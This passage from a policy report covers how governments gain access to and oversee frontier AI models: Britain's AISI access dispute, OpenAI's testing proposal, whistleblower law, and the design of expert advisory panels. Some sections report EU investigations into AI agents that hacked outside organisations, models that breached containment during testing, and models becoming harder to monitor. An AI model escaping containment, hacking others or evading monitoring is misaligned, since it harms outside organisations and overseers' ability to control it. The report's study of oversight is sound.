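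The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account carried by The Straits Times, says that American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters. Butcher, also drawing on the Telegraph, credits the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says that the restored access covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

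The interruption probably lasted longer than the 17 days between the two reports, which accounts of the dispute sometimes give as its length. News of the reversal came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1. By then the approved American organisations had been using the model for well over a month, so any advice from AISI on whether or how to release it would have come too late.

The September episode showed that AISI's voluntary access depended on the consent of a second government as well as the companies. Until then, the main danger had seemed to be that a company would lose interest. When the second government's consent lapsed, Britain had no legal right to invoke and could only rely on a minister to lobby.

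### The ten gaps in Britain's framework

Five weeks after the reversal, on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*. The MPs praised AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, or the disclosure of incidents, or any action when public and company assessments of a model differ. They found ten gaps:

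1. No definition of the harms and levels of risk that are acceptable.
2. No statutory power to get access to models.
3. No independent verification of companies' safety claims.
4. Too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release.
5. No requirement to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. No mandatory reporting of incidents.
7. No power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
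8. Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. Inadequate rules on liability and redress.
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers.

Half of these (the second, third, fifth, sixth and tenth) are about getting reliable information to the government. The committee does not think one law would fill all ten. It suggests combining targeted regulation with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

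The government has so far resisted the central demand, a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for such a law on 6 December, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that companies in the United States and China develop most frontier AI, and that Britain could lose access to the technology if it legislated alone. The committee accepts his premise, noting that most leading developers have their headquarters beyond the reach of British law.

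Reynolds's worry is reasonable, but it can be tested in the EU, where the Commission can now enforce the AI Act. If leading companies keep selling their models there, the danger to Britain is probably modest, although companies might put up with more to stay in the EU because it is a much larger market.

A statutory right of access could also fail if a foreign government objected. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. A British law that applied to models on sale in Britain would not have covered it, and the European powers are limited in the same way because they are tied to the European market. Parliament could write a broader law that covered any developer with a British office, including for models it had not released in Britain. But if Washington objected, the company would have to disobey one government or the other, and in September 2026 an American company would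 have been very unlikely to disobey Washington. Statutory access would therefore protect AISI well if a company grew tired of testing, but if a foreign government objected, it would mainly strengthen Britain's position in negotiations.

### Compulsory testing without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes compulsory testing in the United States. Congress would put the American centre on a permanent legal footing and, once the centre has enough experts and equipment, require it to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. The evaluation would cover the model's abilities, its safeguards and the risk that remains. The centre would recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

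The centre would have a legal deadline. If it missed the deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants organisations certified by the centre to assess the largest developers periodically, covering powerful models used internally and progress towards AI that speeds up AI research. These assessments would go beyond anything AISI can require. In exchange, the federal framework would override state laws on the same risks, including those of California, New York and Illinois.

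There are reasonable arguments against giving a testing centre a veto over releases. Testing methods are new and experts still dispute them, yet a centre that could block a product worth billions would have to defend each decision in court. It might spend its time guarding against legal challenges instead of finding out what models do. Publishing its recommendations would also put some pressure on developers, because a developer that released a model against a public recommendation would struggle to justify that choice to customers, insurers and juries if the model then did harm.

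But the deadline makes the duty depend on the centre's capacity. In the workload example in the previous section, five busy companies send a testing body about 12 models every 30 days. If each model needs six people for 30 days, a staff of 25 can handle four. The other eight would be released unexamined without their developers breaking any rule. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this, since the duty would begin only when the centre was ready and would cover only the most capable systems, but nothing would ensure that the centre stayed ready. Congress could weaken the law without amending it if it held the centre's budget flat while releases sped up. A company could also gain by submitting a model in a busy month or by answering the testers' questions slowly.

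Dropping the deadline would let an understaffed centre hold up a product indefinitely. American merger law has a better compromise. Companies planning a large merger must notify the authorities and wait, usually for 30 days. If the authorities ask for more information, the companies must supply it and then wait again, so answering slowly only delays their own merger. The authorities have to go to court to block the deal. A testing law built the same way would leave the release decision with developers but remove their incentive to stall. It would not help with a centre that is too small.

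Another part of OpenAI's plan would partly offset the problem by barring federal agencies from using any frontier system that had not been through a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that let the deadline lapse could therefore sell to the public but not to the government, so any company with federal customers would have a reason to want the evaluation finished.

### What company staff know

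Employees can tell an overseer things that neither tests nor documents will show. They know which experiments the company cancelled and whether managers shortened a safety review to meet a launch date, and they may know of a model that no outsider has heard of. But they can also be wrong, since an employee may see only one team's work or hold a grudge. Their information is most useful when the overseer can check it, for instance by demanding the document a tip refers to.

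On 13 October 2026, British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why they had left over safety concerns. The MPs then put that evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before hearing from AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Current employees have more recent knowledge of their companies than former employees do, but also more to lose by giving evidence.

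The law protects some employees who report concerns. SB 53 forbids frontier developers in California from retaliating against certain employees who report a substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act on it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the people who use it informed. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may have to rely on more general laws. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the Union's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the act, and the AI Office has a confidential channel for them. OpenAI's blueprint also recommends protecting employees who take credible concerns to company leaders, regulators or "other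 appropriate authorities".

Conversations with private evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for a developer, are a harder case. Suppose a safety researcher tells an evaluator that a model did worse in an internal test than the published report suggests. The company dismisses the researcher for mishandling sensitive information, and the researcher replies that the evaluator needed to know this to do its work.

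When a company dismisses an employee for sharing sensitive information with an outside evaluator, either side could have a point. The company has legitimate secrets, and an employee can reveal too much even while doing work the company wants done. But evaluators depend on candid conversations with the people who know the model, and a rule about sensitive information can cover almost anything useful to them. Colleagues who saw the dismissal would probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators, whatever the company intended.

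The researcher might also lack legal protection. SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and managers, and the American testing centre would presumably count as a federal authority. Private evaluators are not on the list, although OpenAI's blueprint would have the government certify them and give them a regular part in oversight. Legislators could add certified evaluators to the list. Companies could solve part of the problem sooner by specifying in their agreements with evaluators what staff may discuss with them, so employees would know beforehand which conversations are allowed.

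## How expert advisory bodies are set up

Officials who have a company's documents and test results may not be able to interpret them, and no government can employ a specialist in everything a frontier model might do. Many governments therefore appoint boards of outside experts who keep their own jobs and advise part-time. A professor who would not leave a university for the EU's AI Office may agree to advise part-time, and the arrangement costs the public very little. But these advisers earn their living elsewhere, and they depend on officials for most of the confidential material they see.

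Such boards differ more than their names suggest. Most of the differences come out in the answers to seven questions:

- Who appoints the members, and who can remove them?
- Who is eligible?
- What interests must members declare, and can the public read the declarations?
- What confidential information may they see?
- Can they raise a matter that nobody has asked them about?
- Does anyone publish their advice?
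- Does the government have to answer it?

The EU's Scientific Panel has unusually detailed public rules, so it makes a good full example.

### Who sits on the EU Scientific Panel

Article 68 of the AI Act creates the panel. The Commission selects the members, who must have up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI and be independent of every provider of AI systems or models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 68*). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 people, who serve renewable terms of up to two years. The Commission also appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation. They are Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Nicolas Moës.

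The European Commission invited applications in June 2025 (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025) and closed the call on 14 September. It appointed the 60 members on 1 June 2026, more than eight months later and only two months before it could begin enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas listed in the Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025). The panel's subject matter is broad. The areas include testing what models can do, offensive hacking, AI companies' security, and ways to measure the computing power used in training. The call also mentions loss of control, deception by models and recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI).

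At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of the EU or of the three other countries in the European Economic Area: Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each of these 30 countries should have at least one member if it has a suitable candidate, and none may have more than three. On the European Commission's published list, 49 of the 60 members meet the nationality test, one more than the minimum of 48. Seven countries have the maximum of three members, and only Liechtenstein has none.

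The quota is based on nationality, so it is a poor guide to where members work. According to the University of Cambridge, three current members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence sit on the panel, including the chair, along with two former members. The three current members are Irish, Italian and Spanish, so they count as Europeans. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in Germany, announced the selection of three researchers whose Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese nationalities place them in the foreign fifth. The quota probably helps the panel's standing with national governments more than its expertise, although the Commission may leave a country out if that country has no qualified applicant.

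Most members work in academia, according to the Commission. By a rough count based on their best-known posts, about 37 of the 60 work at universities and public research institutes. About 12 come from independent organisations that test frontier models or study how to govern them, such as METR and Apollo Research, and the other 11 are harder to classify. Computer science is by far the most common field. The panel also has at least three lawyers (Céline Castets-Renard, Michèle Finck and Maarten Herbosch), two doctors who specialise in biological threats (Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu) and an economist (Jakub Growiec). Emilija Stojmenova Duh is a former Slovenian minister, and Halldóra Mogensen used to sit in Iceland's parliament.

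### Bans and declarations

Panel members may not be employed by an AI provider, or have a contract with one, when they apply or during their term. Earlier employment is allowed. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton previously worked at OpenAI, and Karl Tuyls at Google DeepMind. Excluding former employees would have deprived the panel of some of its best knowledge of how the companies operate.

The scope of the ban is not entirely clear. The Act's definition of a provider includes public bodies and anyone who releases an AI system free of charge, so it might cover a university that publishes its own language model. Read literally, "a contractual relationship" would also cover a chatbot subscription. The regulation limits the ban to ties "which could affect their independence", and the Commission has to decide which ones do. The ban is harder to apply when a member's employer has an agreement with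 a developer. METR and Apollo Research, for example, test models for the companies that build them, which usually requires some kind of agreement. The ban applies to the expert's own contracts, so the employer's agreement appears to require a declaration rather than disqualify the expert.

Candidates complete a declaration form covering the past five years. They must list jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts, seats on decision-making bodies, and research support that they or their institution received from organisations with an interest in the panel's work. They must also list patents, expert testimony and other positions in which they defended an opinion in the field. They have to declare current investments in one company that exceed €10,000 or carry at least 5% of its votes, and any relevant interests of their spouse, children and parents.

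Declaring an interest doesn't disqualify a candidate. Officials decide whether the interest amounts to a conflict, and if it does, they can reject the candidate or appoint them with restrictions, such as staying out of certain discussions and votes. A former company employee who kept a large shareholding could in principle join on those terms. The Commission publishes members' declarations on its website but uses technical measures to keep them out of search results. Anyone who looks for the declarations there can check how officials handled a particular case. There is evidence from medicine and other fields on whether such declarations prevent biased advice.

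The rules protect the panel from AI companies much better than from the Commission. Members may neither seek nor take instructions from anyone. But the AI Office and the Commission's research centre together provide the panel's secretariat. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission chooses who works on each task and decides whose term to renew. The published list of members, last updated on 5 November 2026, includes Alessandro Abate, who was the AI Office's chief scientific adviser in August. One member out of 60 can't sway many votes, but if Abate still holds both positions, the AI Office's own chief scientific adviser sits on the panel that advises it.

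### What members may see

Panel members have no general right to see company secrets. To request documents from a developer, the member leading the task (the rapporteur) must first get the support of a third of the panel, or 20 people. The rapporteur must then show the AI Office that the task can't be done without the documents and that the request goes no further than necessary. The office has two weeks to decide. If it agrees, it prepares a request for the Commission to send to the company. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons.

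Only the rapporteur and the task's contributors, of whom there are normally two, may read what the company sends, and only for a limited time. They must first explain how they will keep it secure, and the office can still withhold it if it foresees a leak. These limits are reasonable for material that could help a competitor or a criminal, but they mean that 57 of the 60 members may have to vote without seeing the main evidence.

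### The qualified alert, step by step

Most advisory boards answer the questions that officials put to them. The Scientific Panel can also send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a formal warning about a particular model. For example, if Heron, the imagined model that breaks into computer networks, were on sale in Europe and university researchers published evidence that it could disable hospital systems, the panel could send an alert about it.

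1. Some members start to prepare an alert. They don't need permission, and if three of them want to question outside witnesses, the chair can ask the secretariat to arrange a hearing.
2. They check that they have legal grounds. The European Commission's *Article 90* gives two: reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the Act's test for systemic risk. The hospital evidence would come under the first.
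3. They write the alert, which must name a contact at the company and set out the facts and the reasons for concern. It can include information that they gathered themselves.
4. The panel votes. An alert needs a majority of all the members, so at least 31 of the 60 must support it.
5. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure channel, where it can later correct or withdraw it.
6. The office has two weeks to decide what to do. If it asks for more information, it can treat the alert as incomplete until it gets an answer, so the two weeks may stretch.
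7. The office either closes the alert or uses its powers to demand documents, evaluate the model or order measures against it. Before acting it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. Three panel members then advise on the measures.

An alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The developer would then have to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Classification could matter for a model that has dangerous abilities but was trained with less computing power than the legal threshold.

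The alert lets outside experts warn a regulator about a danger it has overlooked or would prefer to overlook. The office must read the warning. This is a strong power for an advisory board, but it has several weaknesses.

The first two steps require only suspicion, whereas the fourth requires 31 people to agree. This protects a company from a few alarmed or hostile members. But if only four specialists understand a danger, they must persuade 27 others, most of whom work in different fields, before an alert can go ahead. The regulation allows for a "silence procedure", under which a text passes unless members object by a deadline. This would make a quick warning much easier, but whether the panel can use it for alerts depends on its own rules.

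Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative may also have trouble getting evidence. Only a rapporteur can ask for company documents, and officials appoint the rapporteurs. Unless the secretariat gives one of the members that role, they may have to rely on public information. An alert about a model that a company uses only internally would be especially hard to write.

The regulation also allows payment only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. An expert is paid for answering the office's questions about testing methods, but apparently not for spending a month documenting a danger that the office has missed. Dedicated people will do that work anyway, but it is odd to pay for the advice that officials want and leave unwelcome advice to volunteers.

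The regulation also doesn't require the office to explain why it has closed an alert, although the office must give reasons when it refuses a request for documents. The secretariat has to publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations", except where they would reveal trade secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. This requirement doesn't mention alerts, so it is unclear whether the public would learn of one at all. Requiring the office to publish a short statement of reasons, with secrets removed, would take little effort and make an inconvenient warning harder to hide.

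### The panel's first six months

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen of the Commission, where they discussed incidents in which companies had lost control of their models, evidence on how easily people can monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement. Five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while the company is still testing it.

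The panel then contributed questions to the formal requests that the AI Office sent to the two companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached its containment, say whether the breach affected the EU, and explain what they had changed as a result. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

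In this case the panel influenced an investigation without issuing an alert, because the office already knew about the incidents and wanted help. Specialists can help by asking more precise questions. An official who asks about "serious incidents" may get a short answer. Asking for all breaches of containment, as a specialist might, makes it harder to leave out embarrassing ones by defining them as not serious. An alert would matter more in a dispute, but the Commission's publications about the panel's first six months don't describe any disputes.

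Members first met in person at the second regular meeting, on 23 November, where they discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, hacking, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. By then almost a quarter of the panel's term had passed, and it was still deciding what to do. A part-time body of 60 people can react quickly to an emergency, as this one did in October, but it is slow to produce its own work.

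### The Advisory Forum

The European Commission appointed a second body, the Advisory Forum, on the same day, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The forum has 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applications, and five permanent members: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and three standards organisations. It covers the whole AI Act, including standards and the practical difficulties of complying.

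People who work for an AI company cannot sit on the Scientific Panel. The Forum exists to represent interests, so working for an AI company is a normal reason to be a member. The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial members, and between small and larger firms among the commercial members, according to Springlex's *Article 67 Advisory forum* (2024). On 16 November the members elected a co-chair for each side, as the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents the non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes, of the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata, represents the commercial members.

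The Advisory Forum gives opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them, and it has no equivalent of the qualified alert. It must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026).

*Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), questions whether the Forum's membership is balanced. ECNL, which has a staff member on the Forum, counts 36 registered non-profits among the 174 members, about 21%, and fears that the Forum could become another channel for lobbying. Academics are also non-commercial, and many of them presumably fall outside the 36, so the figure does not show whether the membership is balanced. ECNL's complaint about timing is stronger. The Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose the members, and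 meanwhile worked on guidelines and on amendments to the Act without the Forum's advice.

Because the two bodies are separate, a small company can tell the Forum that a testing rule would ruin it without having to present this as a neutral scientific judgement. If a single board combined the two, readers of its advice would have to guess which parts came from evidence and which from bargaining.

### The American balance rule and the Homeland Security board

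The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 sets general rules for US government advisory committees. A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work it has to do. Agencies must also ensure that neither the officials who appoint a committee nor any special interest improperly influences its advice. Meetings and papers are normally public. A committee lapses after two years unless the government renews it. It also needs a federal official's approval to meet, which limits its ability to raise issues on its own initiative.

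The American rule deals with company influence by allowing an employee of an AI company on a committee only if people with other views sit there too. The EU panel's ban excludes such employees but does less to ensure a range of opinion among the remaining members. For example, a panel of 60 professors who all thought the danger was exaggerated would comply with the ban.

Balance is also hard to define. On an AI committee, it could mean equal numbers from companies and their critics, equal numbers from those who worry about catastrophe and those who worry about discrimination, or a mix that reflects opinion among researchers. Congress didn't specify which, and in 2008 a federal appeals court refused to decide whether a trade committee was fairly balanced because the law gave judges no usable standard. In practice, agencies therefore have a good deal of freedom to decide what counts as balance.

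The Department of Homeland Security had even more freedom when it set up its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024. President Biden had ordered the board created under a section of the Homeland Security Act that lets the secretary exempt a committee from the 1972 law. The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, chose 22 members to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and airports. Thirteen were chief executives of companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The others included civil-rights leaders, academics, the governor of Maryland and the mayor of Seattle.

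The case for this membership was that companies own much of the infrastructure, and a chief executive who has helped write a guideline can order staff to follow it. But the developers were helping to define their own responsibilities, and with 13 of the 22 seats, the companies could have outvoted everyone else. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, drawn up with the board, that set out what developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and public bodies should each do.

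The board lasted less than nine months. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees, citing misuse of resources, and Trump revoked the order behind the board. A new administration can just as easily dismiss a board of independent professors that no statute protects. The EU panel is safer because abolishing it would require amending the AI Act, although the Commission could still neglect it.

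### Britain's 2023 board and the international panels

The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of AISI, announced a seven-member external advisory board in September 2023. Three members were serving national-security officials, including the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. A fourth, Matt Clifford, was the prime minister's representative for that autumn's AI summit. The others were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher; and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a leading doctor. When the taskforce became AISI that November, the government said the board would continue to advise it.

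The board was external to the taskforce, but most of its members worked for the government. Ministers could set it up in weeks, and the officials on it could discuss secret intelligence that no EU panel member would normally see. It had no statutory basis and no formal right to issue a public warning, and as far as is publicly known, the government never published the board's advice. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the board changed any decision.

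The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant instead to give all member states a common account of the evidence. General Assembly resolution 79/325, adopted in August 2025, gives it 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The secretary-general proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, a limit that the Cambridge group on the EU panel would exceed. The resolution contains no general ban on company employees.

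The UN panel reviews existing research and writes a yearly summary that is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. It cannot demand documents from a developer, and its remit excludes military uses. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. It is therefore uncertain how the panel's advice will be received in the United States, where most leading developers are based.

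The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio chairs it, and AISI provides the secretariat. Governments nominate an expert advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the independent writers decide what the report contains. The report reviews evidence and makes no recommendations. According to *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026), more than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition and over 30 countries backed it. The edition found that policymakers had little information about how companies identify and manage risks in practice. Its writers have no power to demand that information, though an EU panel member can at least request it.

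| Body | Who appoints | Company staff as members | Can raise a matter unasked | Published advice | Duty to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Scientific Panel | European Commission | Barred if employed by an AI provider | Yes, by majority vote | Opinions, with exceptions; alerts unclear | AI Office must decide on an alert, but need not give reasons |
| EU Advisory Forum | European Commission | Yes | Advises on request | Annual report | None |
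| UK Taskforce board, 2023 | UK government | No published rule | Informally | None known | None |
| US Homeland Security board, 2024 | Secretary of Homeland Security | Yes, 13 of 22 ran companies | Within the secretary's remit | One framework | None |
| UN Scientific Panel | General Assembly | No general ban | Within its yearly report | Yes | None |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Governments nominate the advisory panel | Writers are independent | Writers choose the content | Yes | None |

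The last column, which covers duties to respond to advice, is nearly empty, though such duties exist elsewhere. Under Britain's Climate Change Act, ministers must respond in Parliament to the yearly progress report of the independent Climate Change Committee. The American law of 1972 requires the president to tell Congress, within a year of a presidential committee's public report, what the government will do about it or why it will do nothing. A duty to respond leaves the decision with elected politicians but makes it harder for them to ignore advice unnoticed.

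Some people sit on several of these bodies. Bengio was on the British board, chairs the international report and belongs to the EU panel. Governments naturally want the best-known experts, but the same warning from three boards with overlapping members is weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be.

### Two proposals for the United States

Since the Homeland Security board ended, Americans have proposed very different kinds of replacement. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, calls for a bipartisan commission created by Congress. Baird was an adviser to President Biden's commerce secretary. The members would include the leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of public-interest groups and business, AI developers among them. They would have six months to produce a first report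 on four questions:

- What should the federal government do about AI, and what abilities does it need to build?
- What are the responsibilities of developers and of those who deploy AI, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should developers, agencies and allied countries share information?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

Putting legislators on the commission is the most promising part of the design. The people who helped write the recommendations could then vote to pass them, which would partly substitute for a duty to respond to them. Baird's precedents give less reason to expect quick work. Baird's example of work done in six months is a task force on sharing intelligence after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which a private foundation ran. The official 9/11 Commission took far longer. It could also compel witnesses and documents,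 a power that Baird's article does not mention. Without that power, a commission on AI would learn about the companies mainly from what they chose to tell it. The AI commission would also be temporary, and Baird wants Congress to require safety reviews and embedded independent reviewers without waiting for it.

Wallsten, an economist who heads the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, proposes a permanent research institute outside government. It would have about 14 resident scholars and a budget of $12 million a year, slightly less than what the Institute for Progress estimates the American testing centre spends. An endowment that donors could not take back would fund the institute, which would be located away from political capitals. Wallsten argues that government bodies are too exposed to politics, university centres to pressure from their universities, and industry-funded bodies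 to pressure for consensus. The scholars would study how companies and countries compete, whether safety policies change what companies do, and, after an incident, what went wrong.

An endowment would make the institute more independent than any of the boards in the table, but it would be expensive to set up. An endowment that spends 4% a year, a common rate, needs $300 million in capital to provide $12 million annually. Once donors had given the money, nobody could easily redirect the institute if its work became irrelevant.

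Wallsten bases the proposed institute on the RAND Corporation, whose researchers developed much of the theory of nuclear deterrence in the 1940s and 1950s. But RAND worked mainly for the US Air Force, which gave it secret information and was waiting for the results. Wallsten's institute would have no such client, and it would not need access to companies' models because it would study institutions and incentives. It could therefore help a government decide how much risk to accept from models like Heron, but it could not tell the government how dangerous Heron is.

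## Whether independence and diversity improve expert advice

The EU bars AI companies' employees from its Scientific Panel, and American law requires advisory committees to have balanced points of view. The European rule is based on the assumption that advisers with nothing to gain will judge better, and the American rule on the assumption that a diverse group will judge better than a uniform one. Both assumptions are plausible, but the evidence is mixed and comes mostly from medicine.

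### What independence and diversity mean

An adviser is financially independent if her income and savings don't depend on any company that her advice affects. Career independence means her next job, promotion or grant doesn't depend on people who care what she says. Intellectual independence means she is ready to change her mind, which is harder if she has staked her reputation on one answer. Political independence means the government can't give her instructions or punish her for unwelcome advice.

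A tenured professor of computer science might have a blank declaration of interests because she owns no AI shares and has never taken a company's money. But she might also hope to spend her next sabbatical at a frontier developer, have written a well-known book arguing that language models will never be dangerous, and be waiting for the minister who appointed her to decide next spring whether to renew her term. She would have financial independence but lack the other three kinds. A retired engineer with no published opinions and no wish for a second term could have those three kinds but lack financial independence, if most of his savings are shares in his old employer.

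Declaration forms mainly reveal financial ties, because officials can count money but have no similar way to measure how attached someone is to a theory.

Panels can vary by discipline, by sector (universities, companies, government, campaign groups) and by viewpoint on AI risk. A biologist, a lawyer and a computer scientist come from different disciplines, but if all three work at universities and think an AI catastrophe very unlikely, the panel is uniform in sector and viewpoint. Viewpoint is the hardest to manage, because if officials ask candidates how likely they think a catastrophe is, they can also pick the people whose answers they like.

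### How shared errors shrink a panel

A panel's average estimate is usually more accurate than a typical member's because some members guess too high, others too low, and the errors partly cancel. The errors cancel less when members trained in the same departments, read the same papers and rely on the same test results, because such people tend to be wrong in the same direction.

Suppose n advisers each estimate how often a model could break into a hospital's network, and the panel takes the average. Let each adviser's error have the same variance, σ², which is a measure of how widely the errors spread. Let r be the average correlation between two advisers' errors, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The variance of the panel's error is then

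σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If m advisers had completely unrelated errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many such advisers the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Average correlation r | Worth of 10 advisers | Worth of 60 advisers | Limit for a panel of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 15.2 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

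At a correlation of 0.3, expanding a panel from ten people to 60 adds the equivalent of only half an independent adviser. Ten people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth more than 60 with a correlation of 0.3. A large panel like the EU's can still be useful because it covers more specialisms, but its size adds little accuracy on questions that all its members approach in the same way.

The formula assumes that members are equally skilled, that their opinions count equally and that their errors average out to zero over many questions. If the whole field relies on a misleading test, even a perfectly mixed panel will share the mistake. The formula also applies to averaging estimates, but a panel looking for overlooked dangers may need only one member who notices. No one has a good measurement of r for an AI panel, and getting one would be hard because few of the questions have known answers yet.

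The same arithmetic shows that replacing an expert with someone somewhat less accurate can improve the average estimate if the newcomer's errors are unrelated to the other expert's. If two experts' estimates are typically off by 10 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, their average is typically off by 8.9 points. Replacing one of them with an outsider who is typically off by 14 points, but whose errors are unrelated, reduces the average's typical error to 8.6 points. If the outsider is typically off by 16 points, the average's error rises to 9.4 points instead.

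### The claim that diversity beats ability

Hong and Page (2004) make a bolder claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their simulation, 2,000 points form a circle, and each has a random value between 0 and 100. A problem-solver has three fixed step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It tries them in turn, moves whenever a step leads to a higher value, and stops when none does. In a group, each member starts where the last one got stuck, and the search ends when no member can find a higher value.

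The ten best problem-solvers together reached an average of 92.56 with steps of up to 12 places, while ten chosen at random reached 94.53. With steps of up to 20 places, the scores were 93.52 and 96.08. The best individuals tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck at the same points. The random group's lead shrank when the groups had 20 members.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem with four main conditions:

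- Nobody ever finishes at a worse solution than the one they started from.
- Nobody always finds the best solution alone.
- Whenever a solution can be improved, somebody in the pool can improve it.
- One problem-solver is better than all the others.

Under these conditions there are group sizes at which a random group beats a group of the best individuals, with probability one.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that this amounts to very little. She gives an example with six problem-solvers. A group chosen by rolling a die 50 times will almost certainly include all six, who by assumption always find the best solution together. If the die is instead rolled 10,000 times and the 50 best are kept, they will almost certainly all be copies of the best problem-solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. The random group does better because the other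 group is all copies, and a government choosing 60 advisers from several hundred applicants can't fill its panel with copies of the best applicant.

Thompson also found that the theorem holds only if no two solutions have the same value, and that the theorem doesn't explain the simulation's result. When Thompson reran the simulation, the most diverse groups possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median random group. Thompson therefore attributed the original result to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search.

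Philosophers have defended parts of the original argument. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* dismisses Thompson's mathematical objections but accepts that randomness matters, while *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends diversity as the explanation and calls for clearer measures of it. Others have tested how far the result extends. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) reports that the result depends on how random the problem is. When every point has a random value, a problem-solver who knows one part of the circle learns nothing about the next, so there is no expertise to acquire. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the models and concludes that they can't reliably show when diversity beats ability. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) presents a rival theorem in which ability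 matters much more under realistic assumptions.

Thompson's main point is correct, and the theorem gives a government no reason to prefer random applicants to good ones. A government still has a good reason, separate from the theorem, to choose the able candidate whose training differs most from that of the existing members. People with similar training are more likely to make the same errors, and shared errors don't cancel out when their judgments are combined.

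### What the votes of drug advisers show

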